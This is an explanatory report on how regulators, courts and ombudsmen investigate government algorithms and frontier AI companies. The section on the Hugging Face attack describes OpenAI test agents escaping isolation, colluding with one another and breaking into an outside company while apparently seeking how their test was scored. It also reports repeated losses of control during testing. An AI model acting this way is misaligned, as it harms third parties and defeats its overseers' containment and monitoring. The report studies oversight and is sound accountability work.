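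According to Parallel Parliament, in March 2026 the Post Office was opposing the first appeal over Capture, the accounting software that some branches used before Horizon.

### Experts who work for the court

Dutch administrative courts can get technical help without relying on the parties' experts. In planning and environmental disputes, they can ask STAB (Stichting Advisering Bestuursrechtspraak), a state-funded foundation, to investigate technical questions. A STAB specialist studies the file, can talk to both sides and visit the site, and then writes a report, which both sides can comment on before the court decides.

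This has several advantages over the English method. A resident who challenges a permit gets the same expert as the government and doesn't pay for the report. The specialist has no client to please, and learns where calculations tend to go wrong by examining similar ones in many cases. Coyne and Worden each had to learn an enormous system for one trial. In 2010 a neutral specialist with access to Fujitsu's premises might have found the error log before Misra's jury reached its verdict.

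But a court that hears only one expert may adopt that expert's mistakes. A neutral specialist might also have believed Fujitsu's description of the log and never opened it. Coyne had a strong reason to keep looking, because his clients' case depended on what he found. The best arrangement would probably be a court expert with a legal right to see a system's records, plus enough public money for the weaker side to hire someone to criticise the expert's report. STAB's experience is in matters such as noise, soil and emissions, so a court hearing a case about a welfare score would need different specialists.

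### The Council of State's review of its own rulings

The worst failure of the Dutch courts came from their reading of the law, and a software expert could not have prevented it. Until October 2019, the Council of State accepted demands that parents repay a whole year's childcare benefit if they could not prove they had paid their full share of the costs, because it held that the law required full repayment.

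In November 2021 the Council of State published a review of these cases. It concluded that it had kept to its strict "all or nothing" reading for too long. It also wanted more dissent among its judges and more attention to signs that a law was having harsh effects. The Council was unusually frank for a court, but it published the review after the government had resigned over the scandal.

The Council of State was still upholding these demands in May 2017, when it ordered ministers to publish the assumptions behind AERIUS. The environmental groups in that case brought specialists and challenged the whole permit system, while the parents came one family at a time, disputing their own receipts and payments. Even if the court had ordered the tax administration to disclose its risk-scoring model, the parents would still have had to repay everything under the court's reading of the law.

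## Investigations of frontier AI companies by regulators, prosecutors and courts

In 2023 regulators and courts began to shift their attention from government software to the companies that build frontier AI. Unlike a welfare department, such a company is often based abroad and may dispute an investigator's authority. Most investigators asked how a company had obtained its data or whether it had acted lawfully, and very few tried to establish what a model can do or tends to do.

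### Italy's fine and the court that annulled it

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. On 20 March 2023 a data breach let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* recounts. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used an emergency power to stop OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked the service in Italy. OpenAI restored access on 28 April after explaining its use of data more fully, giving people a way to object and asking users to confirm their age.

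The Garante got these changes in four weeks without examining the model. Anyone could find the problems by reading OpenAI's privacy policy or by signing up, which required no proof of age.

The full investigation ended in November 2024 with a fine of €15 million. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* lists the alleged breaches. OpenAI allegedly did not notify the Garante of the data breach, had no legal basis for training its models on personal data, gave people inadequate information, did not verify users' ages and failed to run an information campaign that the Garante had ordered earlier. These allegations all concern data or the company's conduct, so the Garante could rely on documents and legal analysis.

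The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. It considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, a single procedural point according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine*. Under EU privacy law, the authority in the country of a company's main European establishment normally leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no European establishment when the breach occurred, but it set one up in Ireland during the Garante's investigation. The Garante sent its file to the Irish authority to deal with any continuing breaches and continued to handle the earlier ones itself. The court held that Italy had no right to judge OpenAI at all.

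Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls the fine the only final enforcement action of its kind in Europe. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training ChatGPT on personal data, so the paper goes too far when it says the judgment overturned the fine's substance.

The rule about lead authorities is useful because without it a company could face some thirty investigations of the same product. But if a company can change its regulator by opening an office during an investigation, the first regulator's work may be wasted. The Garante's decision to divide the case was more sensible, because it had already spent more than a year investigating conduct that predated the Irish office.

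### Ireland, Britain and Grok

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI developed and built into the social network X. X's European subsidiary is in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads the EU's privacy cases against X. In August 2024 the commission asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' public posts. X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected between 7 May and 1 August, and made that commitment permanent in September.

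The commission opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025. In February 2026 it opened another, into sexualised images that Grok had made of real people without their consent. That November it asked X to stop training AI on information that Grok Bot, an AI agent, collected about third parties. X confirmed it had suspended this use, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*.

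Requests like these can stop a practice much faster than a fine, but a pause applies only to future training and does not change models already trained on the data. To check whether X had kept its promise, the commission would need the company's training records or a reliable test for personal data inside a model, such as those the French regulator's PANAME project aims to provide.

The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) draws on the regulator's supervision of AI products from 2021 to 2025. The report's observations on the technology cover transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions. These are sensible priorities for a privacy regulator, but a company could satisfy the Commission on all six and still release a model that helps people break into computers.

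Britain's ICO opened its own investigation of X and xAI in February 2026 to determine whether the companies had used personal data lawfully when Grok produced sexualised images, and whether they had built in adequate safeguards. The case would suit the regulator's new power to make a company pay for an outside report, because the ICO has to establish which safeguards existed and when. As of early December 2026, neither the Irish nor the British regulator appears to have published a final decision on Grok.

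### The Paris investigation of X

French prosecutors began investigating X in early 2025 after complaints from members of parliament, according to Morales (2026), in *Justicia francesa cita a declarar a Musk y allana sede de X*. They first suspected that X had manipulated the algorithm that chooses which posts people see. On 2 January 2026, two members of parliament contacted the prosecutors about thousands of sexual deepfakes that Grok had generated, and the prosecutors added them to the investigation. The maximum penalty for that offence is two years in prison and a fine of €60,000, according to itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*.

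The two subjects required very different evidence. Grok published its images on X, so investigators could collect them as they would other web content. To show that somebody had manipulated the recommendation algorithm, they needed the algorithm, its earlier versions and records of who had changed it.

X refused to provide the algorithm. In July 2025 the company said that French authorities had asked for access to the algorithm and to real-time data on all posts, and that they intended to have two researchers, David Chavalarias and Maziyar Panahi, analyse the material. Chavalarias had helped launch a campaign to get people to leave X. Panahi said he was not involved and that his name had come up by mistake. X denied the allegations and called the investigation politically motivated.

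X's objection to Chavalarias has some merit, because a court would reasonably doubt an expert who had campaigned against the company he was examining. But X used the objection to justify withholding the evidence from everyone, when it was only a reason to ask for a different expert. PEReN, the French government's shared team of data scientists, was an obvious alternative.

On 3 February 2026, French police searched X's Paris office with help from Europol, the EU's police agency. Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the investigation included Holocaust denial by the chatbot Grok and the promotion of far-right content. X called the search political theatre. A search can produce emails and documents that a company would not have volunteered, but police are unlikely to find a working copy of Grok in a branch office.

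The prosecutors also summoned Musk for questioning on 20 April, but he did not appear. On 7 May they handed the case to investigating judges, who have wider powers. They asked the judges to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). This step makes someone a formal suspect and comes well before any trial. If a person ignores the judges' summons, the judges can issue a warrant with the same effect.

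In August, Johanna Brousse, the head of the prosecutors' cybercrime section, was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, in a book that was about to go on sale (Noude, 2026, *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*). This seems unwise, because a prosecutor who argues a pending case in a book makes X's complaint about political motives easier to believe.

### How a court opened OpenAI's data

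The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. Authors and other newspapers brought similar cases, and in 2025 many of the cases were brought together before Judge Sidney Stein in New York, with Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handling disputes over evidence. To find out which of their works OpenAI had used in training and how often ChatGPT reproduced them, the plaintiffs needed access to two collections that were too large to print or read.

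The first was the training data. In a related case in California, OpenAI and a group of authors agreed in 2024 that the authors' lawyers and experts could inspect the data in a secure room, on a computer without an internet connection. They could take notes, but could not copy the data into them or bring recording devices.

OpenAI instead gave the newspapers two virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a larger system, and their experts used these to search the training data for newspaper articles. By mid-November 2024 the newspapers' lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching. OpenAI's engineers then erased the search results on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original file names and folders, so the newspapers could not use it to show where their articles had gone.

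The newspapers' lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a change the newspapers had requested. Whoever was at fault, the investigators had kept the only copy of their work on a machine that OpenAI controlled. A court could prevent such a loss by having a neutral third party hold an encrypted backup.

The second collection consisted of people's conversations with ChatGPT. The court gave the plaintiffs access in four stages:

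1. *Preservation.* In May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had erased. The order did not cover business customers with the strictest privacy terms. OpenAI's duty to keep saving new logs ended that September, but it had to retain those it had already set aside.
2. *Sampling.* OpenAI held tens of billions of logs. The parties settled on a random sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024.
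3. *De-identification.* OpenAI ran software over the sample to remove names, contact details and other information that could identify someone.
4. *Restricted access.* The plaintiffs' lawyers and experts could use the logs only for the case, under a court order protecting confidential material.

OpenAI then objected to handing over the whole sample of 20 million conversations, arguing that more than 99.99% had nothing to do with the case. It proposed to search the sample for conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works and disclose only those. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample in November 2025 and refused to reconsider in December. Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026. The judges reasoned that even conversations without copied text were relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, which depends partly on what people use ChatGPT for.

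The plaintiffs also needed the irrelevant conversations to calculate a rate, just as investigators of a risk score need data on the people it didn't select. If OpenAI's figure is right, up to 2,000 of the 20 million conversations could be relevant. A count of 2,000 in a random sample gives the overall rate to within about 4%. If OpenAI held 20 billion comparable conversations, about two million would be relevant at that rate. If OpenAI had run the search itself, the plaintiffs would have had to trust its search terms, which might have missed paraphrased articles.

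OpenAI had legitimate privacy concerns. It pointed out that each log contained a whole conversation, which reveals much more than a single question. Software can delete a name, but a user who describes a rare illness and a job in a small town may remain recognisable. ChatGPT users had little say in the matter, and Wang refused individual users' requests to join the case.

De-identification can also damage the evidence. If the software replaces the names in a copied newspaper article, a search for matching passages may miss the copy. The plaintiffs would need to test this by running a few hundred known articles through the same software and counting how many their search still found.

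Each side hired its own technical experts, as in the Horizon trial. The New York Times alone reported spending $10.8 million on its AI litigation in 2024, about a third of the French privacy regulator's annual budget. The orders determined what the plaintiffs could see and left infringement for later. They show that a judge without technical training can open an enormous system to inspection by deciding what the owner must keep, how large the sample should be and who may look at it.

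### California's lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. On 3 August fifteen state attorneys general, the officials who enforce consumer law in US states, demanded transparency from OpenAI in a letter, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that they also directed OpenAI to preserve all materials "relating in any way" to the intrusion.

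Three weeks later, Alabama issued a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information (Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)). California opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* also mentions reports of a widening federal inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

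California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two old, general laws, one against unfair or deceptive business practices and one against public nuisances, which are activities that endanger the community. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

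These laws suit an office without a laboratory because Bonta does not have to explain why the agents behaved as they did. He can argue that OpenAI promised secure testing and constant monitoring, knew its models were dangerous, and tested them without adequate safeguards. By Bonta's account, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If that is right, it is strong evidence that the monitoring was inadequate, and a judge can understand it without knowing how a language model works.

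Bonta's investigation has produced little evidence from inside the company. He alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI did admit to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number is alarming but hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counts as a loss of control, how serious each case was and how many tests it ran. Bonta says the company refused to provide details of all the incidents.

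Like many American complaints, Bonta's is based on "information and belief", which means the state believes the allegations but has not yet proved them. The Florida Attorney General, who filed a separate suit against OpenAI in June 2026, claimed personal knowledge only of the company's public statements.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singled out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack, and said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. That other laboratories have the same problem is a weak defence, because a company can create a nuisance even if its competitors do too. The claim of constructive engagement conflicts with Bonta's account, and a judge may eventually have to compare the subpoenas with what OpenAI sent.

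The case has barely begun. In a newsletter six days after filing, Bonta repeated his claim that OpenAI had put "growth and speed ahead of safety" (The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)). The lawsuit may help him most by letting him ask a judge to enforce disclosure. The copyright cases offer a ready method, which is to preserve all records of the agents' activity, draw a random sample and let the state's experts examine it under a protective order.

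### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI gave other outsiders much better access when it invited METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. Two of the three investigators worked for METR, and the third came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

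| | California's attorney general | METR |
|---|---|---|
| **Basis for access** | Subpoenas | OpenAI's invitation |
| **Material received** | By Bonta's account, public information and a few dozen redacted messages | About 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, the agents' messages to each other, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| **Limits on scope** | State law and the courts | Dates chosen by OpenAI and seven agreed questions |
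| **Control over publication** | The attorney general, subject to any court order on confidential material | OpenAI could remove non-public information |
| **Possible consequence** | A court order and penalties | None directly |

The investigators first spent two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July, working with about 285 records. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they were a poor sample for learning how the agents usually behaved. After the investigators raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited them back twice in August. On the last visit, it supplied 1,196 records covering agents that had used the main message board, whether or not they had joined the attack.

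They then checked whether the new collection was complete. They picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the record of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An ombudsman could check a welfare agency's files the same way, by starting from letters that claimants had received and looking for the decision behind each.

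The three investigators could not read all the records in six days, since many ran to millions of words or word fragments. They gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that some of the agents in the incident had also used. The analysing agents made errors that the investigators took some time to notice, and tended to accept the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The investigators could not rule out that the model had lied to them. Giving part of the work to another company's model and comparing the results would have been better, though OpenAI might have resisted sending its records to a competitor.

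Despite these limits, the investigators established that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were communicating, and that some 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents seemed to be looking for information about how the test was scored. The investigators also recorded that OpenAI paused a number of tests after a security investigation began on 5 July, and approved restarting experiments on 7 July. These dates are relevant to Bonta's claim that the company missed warning signs.

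But the investigators could not say whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate, a question central to California's lawsuit, because it was outside their scope. Their scope also excluded the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and how the behaviour had arisen in training.

The investigators were also not fully independent. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general terms of the arrangement, although the investigators said it had made no important redactions beyond those they pointed out. They admitted that they made some editorial decisions partly because they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders. One reader of the version on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for the kind of access that official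 investigators get after a plane crash.

That criticism is fair, but the invitation was still valuable. Cotra writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published on Planned Obsolescence, that the work began a week before OpenAI gave a public talk about the incident. No regulator had comparable access so early, and few could have afforded the $400,000 in model use, which is close to what the French privacy regulator's AI service probably costs in a year.

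### Questions about a model's behaviour

A regulator can use records and public statements to find out whether a company had permission to use certain data or kept a promise to its customers. But finding out what a model tends to do requires running it many times under different conditions and counting the results.

The investigators at OpenAI could read what the agents in the attack had written about their reasons in July, but could not test whether the model behind about 95% of those agents would behave the same way with clearer instructions or a different task. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model, and said its own researchers could not use it either. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation should examine whether a model would have done something worse in other circumstances,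 and trace the behaviour to particular training runs. METR expects this to take weeks or months.

In the copyright case, a random sample of ChatGPT conversations measures how often the model reproduced articles for ordinary users. The New York Times had separately used its own prompts to test what the model could be made to reproduce, which the sample doesn't measure, and OpenAI accused the newspaper of "hacking" ChatGPT to get the results. Both kinds of evidence are legitimate, but a model that almost never copies an article in normal use may still have memorised thousands of them.

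Regulators investigating Grok could test the public version without X's permission. They would need to be careful, because making a sexual image of a child can be a crime even during a test. They would also learn only how Grok behaves on the day of the test, which may differ from how it behaved in January 2026.

The model that took part in the attack on Hugging Face still seems to exist in encrypted form. A court could order OpenAI to keep it and let independent experts run it on isolated computers, much as the authors' experts inspected the training data. The judge would have to weigh the value of the evidence against the danger of restarting the model, and would need technical advice from someone other than OpenAI to do so.

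## Which methods carry over to frontier AI

Every method that worked on government software depended on some condition, such as an official who had to answer questions or a formula short enough to read. Some of these conditions also hold for frontier AI companies, but others don't, because the companies are private and often foreign, guard their models as trade and security secrets, replace them within months, and employ many of the people who understand them best. Investigators can generally still find out what a company's staff did, but they struggle to predict how its models will behave.

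### Starting without a complaint

An ombudsman usually starts with an official decision and a person it harmed. A frontier model makes no official decisions, and the people it harms may never learn that a model was involved.

New reporting channels fill part of this gap. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, opened three in summer 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Anyone can use one to complain about an AI system that the Office supervises, such as a chatbot sold by the company that built the model behind it. Another takes complaints about the model itself from businesses that build products on it (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). Complainants must identify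 themselves, but the third channel lets people who work with a developer report violations anonymously (PPC Land, *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*).

The anonymous channel is probably the most valuable, because employees see failed tests that no customer would notice. American state laws also require developers to report serious incidents. But a company can report only what it has noticed, and California alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face from the victim.

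### Compelled documents and testimony

The royal commission on Robodebt relied heavily on internal emails that it had the power to demand. Frontier developers have many similar records, so whether this method carries over depends mainly on who can demand them. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the new state laws, and Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports the deadlines set by the White House.

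| Law or commitment | What it provides | Date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The AI Office can demand information, test models, restrict them and impose fines | Since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 77 | Bodies that protect fundamental rights can get documents about high-risk systems | Developers' main duties for the listed uses start on 2 December 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, whistleblower protection, incident reports within 15 days | Since January 2026 |
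| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audits of large developers | Law from the start of 2027, audits from 2028 |
| White House commitments (voluntary) | Internal safety teams and outside auditors at Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | By 31 December 2026, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027 |

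The AI Office has the strongest powers of any body in the table. Developers must supply the information it requests, and it can fine them for incomplete or misleading answers. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026), so a foreign company that wants European customers has a good reason to answer. In extreme cases the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September (quoted in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

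The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, only three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) then reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent requests under the Act, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). By contrast, the Australian Ombudsman, which was misled, made only informal requests.

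Testimony carries over less well. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended law, shows that the Office can inspect premises when it investigates certain AI systems, including those whose supplier also built the underlying model. The articles on the models themselves do not let it do this, and none lets it question an engineer under oath, which a royal commission or an American court could do.

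The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic may also fail because the Act largely exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market. Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents. It doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, but that phrase describes planned trials, and these agents were supposed to stay inside a closed environment. It would be strange if a company were exempt from safety rules because it had tried and failed to isolate its agents. Still, the Commission would be wise to base its case on any models involved that were already on sale in Europe.

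### Conduct against stated rules

Australia's Ombudsman judged the Targeted Compliance Framework by comparing what agencies did with what a statute required. This required a text precise enough for the Ombudsman to tell whether a process complied with it. For frontier AI, the nearest equivalent to the statute is a safety framework, in which a developer explains which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model proves too dangerous.

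California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. It also forbids materially misleading statements about compliance. A lawyer can therefore assess whether a company did what it promised without having to decide whether its model is safe.

The investigator first gets the version that was in force on the relevant day, then turns each promise into a question with a yes-or-no answer, and asks for the record that should exist if the company kept it. The promises in this table are invented:

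| Promise | Evidence | Who can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| We test every model for hacking skills before release | Dates of the test report and the release | A lawyer |
| An outside team checks every quarter that our test computers are isolated | Contracts, reports and records of repairs | A lawyer, with a programmer for the repairs |
| Our safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests | Results of repeated tests | A specialist |
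| We keep risks at an acceptable level | Nothing specific | Nobody |

Unlike a welfare department, a frontier AI company writes its own rules, so it can avoid breaking them by promising little. California requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the public can at least see when it weakens its commitments.

A code written by others is harder for a company to weaken than one it wrote itself. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Meta has not signed, and X signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the law, so an investigator has to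 establish which standard the company claims to follow before testing whether it does.

### Reconstruction from logs

Eight surviving scorecards from the childcare benefits model allowed Dutch investigators to show how it had treated foreign parents. Frontier developers often keep much more detailed records. An AI agent's log can include every command the agent gave and much of its written reasoning, as METR's investigation at OpenAI showed.

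A log records only what one version of a model did on one occasion, and the company may have since replaced that version, its instructions and the software it could use.

Caputo proposes that American agencies keep a dossier on each AI system they use, including its purpose, test results and successive versions. An update that changed the system enough to amount to a rule change would trigger a new legal process. Developers could keep similar records, along with a working copy of every model they have released or given to autonomous agents. Storage would be cheap, since a model of a trillion numbers at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, about the capacity of an ordinary external hard drive. Security is the harder problem, because a thief could steal any of the copies.

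The amended AI Act lets the AI Office order companies to retain data and documents about the AI systems it supervises, but the articles on general-purpose models don't expressly include the same power. This gap is unfortunate because an old model may be the most important evidence.

### Outcome statistics

The audit of Dutch student grants worked because DUO had a record of everyone it had scored and a countable result. AI companies also hold enormous numbers of records, and the plaintiffs in the New York copyright case obtained a random sample of 20 million conversations. Statistical analysis should therefore work for frequent harms, such as a chatbot giving worse career advice to women.

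Tests work much less well for rare and serious failures. Suppose testers run an agent 10,000 times and it never breaks out of its test environment. By a standard rule of thumb, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 in 10,000. If customers start a million such tasks a day, there could still be up to 300 break-outs daily. This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble normal use.

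Testers looking for rare dangers have to search for circumstances in which the model misbehaves, which takes skilled staff and a lot of computing power. Zaccour and colleagues note that data protection authorities may have the legal power to audit algorithms but lack the resources, and typically choose other kinds of investigation.

### Access to code and weights

Reading the French family benefits fund's code was useful because a short formula produced the score. A frontier model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute its output, can't be read this way. A specialist who has the weights can still run tests that an ordinary user can't, such as retraining the model slightly to see what it can do without its safeguards.

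Zaccour and colleagues describe a classification that distinguishes this *white-box* access from *black-box* access, in which the auditor can only send requests and read the answers. It also includes *outside-the-box* access to documents, such as descriptions of the company's methods and internal test results. A generalist body will usually learn most from these documents.

Source code for the ordinary software around the model also remains useful. A competent programmer could read it to check whether a test computer was able to reach the internet, who could change its settings and whether an alarm would have warned staff.

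The AI Act allows the Commission to request access to a model, including its source code. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) explains that detailed rules on the technical means of access took effect on 10 August 2026. Investigators may request only data that they strictly need, and must protect the data and delete them afterwards. These limits are reasonable, since a regulator that collected the weights of several frontier models would become an attractive target for spies. In most cases, experts should inspect the model where it is held, as experts for the authors suing OpenAI did when they examined its training data in a secure room.

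### Auditors whom the company pays

The Dutch Court of Audit chose which algorithms to examine, wrote the questions, and didn't get its income from the agencies it audited. None of this is true when a company hires its own auditor, as the White House commitments envisage.

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires audits of this kind. The largest online platforms must have an independent audit every year, but they choose and pay the auditors. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared four of the first reports, which were Ernst & Young's audits of YouTube, Facebook and Instagram and KPMG's audit of TikTok.

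One rule forbids platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. YouTube's auditors wrote that they had validated how the platform separated minors from adults, but gave no method or error rate. Facebook and Instagram's auditors defined reasonable certainty by the age that users had entered themselves, so a 13-year-old who claimed to be 20 would have counted as an adult.

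KPMG was more candid about another rule, which gives users control over recommendations. It said it couldn't get enough evidence to determine whether TikTok's controls had worked throughout the period. Solarova and colleagues found that auditors tended to admit limits when their conclusions were negative and make unsupported claims when they were positive. This gives auditors who want to keep a client an incentive to admit less.

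The study doesn't prove that payment made the auditors lenient. TikTok paid KPMG too, and the researchers had no audits by publicly funded firms for comparison. They also read only the public versions of four reports. They have stronger evidence that the lack of agreed measurements let auditors satisfy the same rule in completely different ways.

The researchers want auditors to add tests with simulated users. For example, accounts that differ only in age could use a platform for up to an hour a day for 20 days while software counts the personalised advertisements. This is a good idea, but the researchers would infer that a platform was profiling minors if it didn't show minors' accounts significantly fewer of these advertisements than adults' accounts. That inference is faulty because, with too few accounts, even a large difference may not be statistically significant, so a platform that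 obeyed the law could easily fail. Auditors should decide beforehand how small a difference would count as a breach, and use enough accounts to detect it.

The White House deadlines could cause a similar problem with standards, because companies have to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due. Illinois has until 2028 to design a better system. A regulator could assign an auditor to each company, charge the company for the work, and repeat a few of the tests itself. The AI Act is a partial precedent for charging companies, since the AI Office can recover the full cost of its supervision from those that break the rules on AI systems.

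### Independent experts

An expert panel is useful if its members know more than the investigator and don't depend on the organisation under review. Such independence is hard to find in frontier AI, where the companies employ much of the relevant talent and control access to the best models.

The AI Office's Scientific Panel has 60 independent members, ten times as many as Britain's Technology Advisory Panel had in 2025. Most are academics, and their declarations of interest are public, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. They met on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

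The panel can also act on its own initiative. It can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model if a simple majority of its members agree, and it can seek information about one if a third do, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. An alert can lead to a full evaluation of the model.

In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 employees, including 38 on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to Soares. The Commission has proposed 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget.

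### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain has gone further in building technical expertise. In 2023 the government set up the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, to test advanced models. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of about £66 million, more than twice that of France's privacy regulator.

The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test in which two OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, attacked its hardest simulated company network. Both took control of the network in every completed run. The institute concluded that this supported OpenAI's decision to rate the models "Critical" for cyber risk. No ombudsman or privacy regulator could have checked the rating this way. The test may overstate the danger somewhat, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models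 extra access at the start.

The institute has no legal power to demand a model or a document, and it can't fine anyone. It depends on companies' consent, which is easier to get when its results agree with theirs. If it found that a company had rated a model too low, the company could refuse to provide the next one, and the institute could do little except publicize the refusal. The institute also belongs to a government department that wants AI companies to invest in Britain, so it is less independent than an audit office.

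### What rights bodies can do under Article 77

The AI Act gives equality bodies, data protection authorities and similar institutions a way to use other people's technical staff. Suppose an equality body suspects that a recruitment tool, built on a frontier model, ranks women too low:

1. The equality body asks the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, for the tool's documentation. The authority must respond without undue delay and get the documents from the company if necessary.
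2. If the documents don't settle the matter, the equality body can ask for a technical test. The authority must organise it and involve the equality body closely.
3. If the authority can't finish its own investigation because the developer of the underlying model holds the information, it can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant.

The equality body doesn't need engineers for any of this, but it needs to know what to ask the testers to measure. It could start with the selection rates for men and women.

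Since amendments in July 2026, requests under Article 77 have gone through the market surveillance authority, which could cause delays. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex preserves any power a rights body already has to question companies directly. It also postpones the main duties for high-risk systems in fields such as recruitment, benefits and policing from August 2026 to December 2027. Until then, a rights body may request documents that the law does not yet require. Article 77 covers only high-risk uses, so it offers no direct way to investigate whether a model can break into computers.

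### New regulators or stronger old ones

The main argument for a specialist regulator is that AI specialists are scarce. If one authority in each of the EU's 27 countries hired a six-person AI team, the size of the French privacy regulator's, they would need 162 specialists, more than the AI Office's whole staff. A central team can also build secure facilities and follow each model from one version to the next. In the United States, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a permanent AI Safety Board in September, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*).

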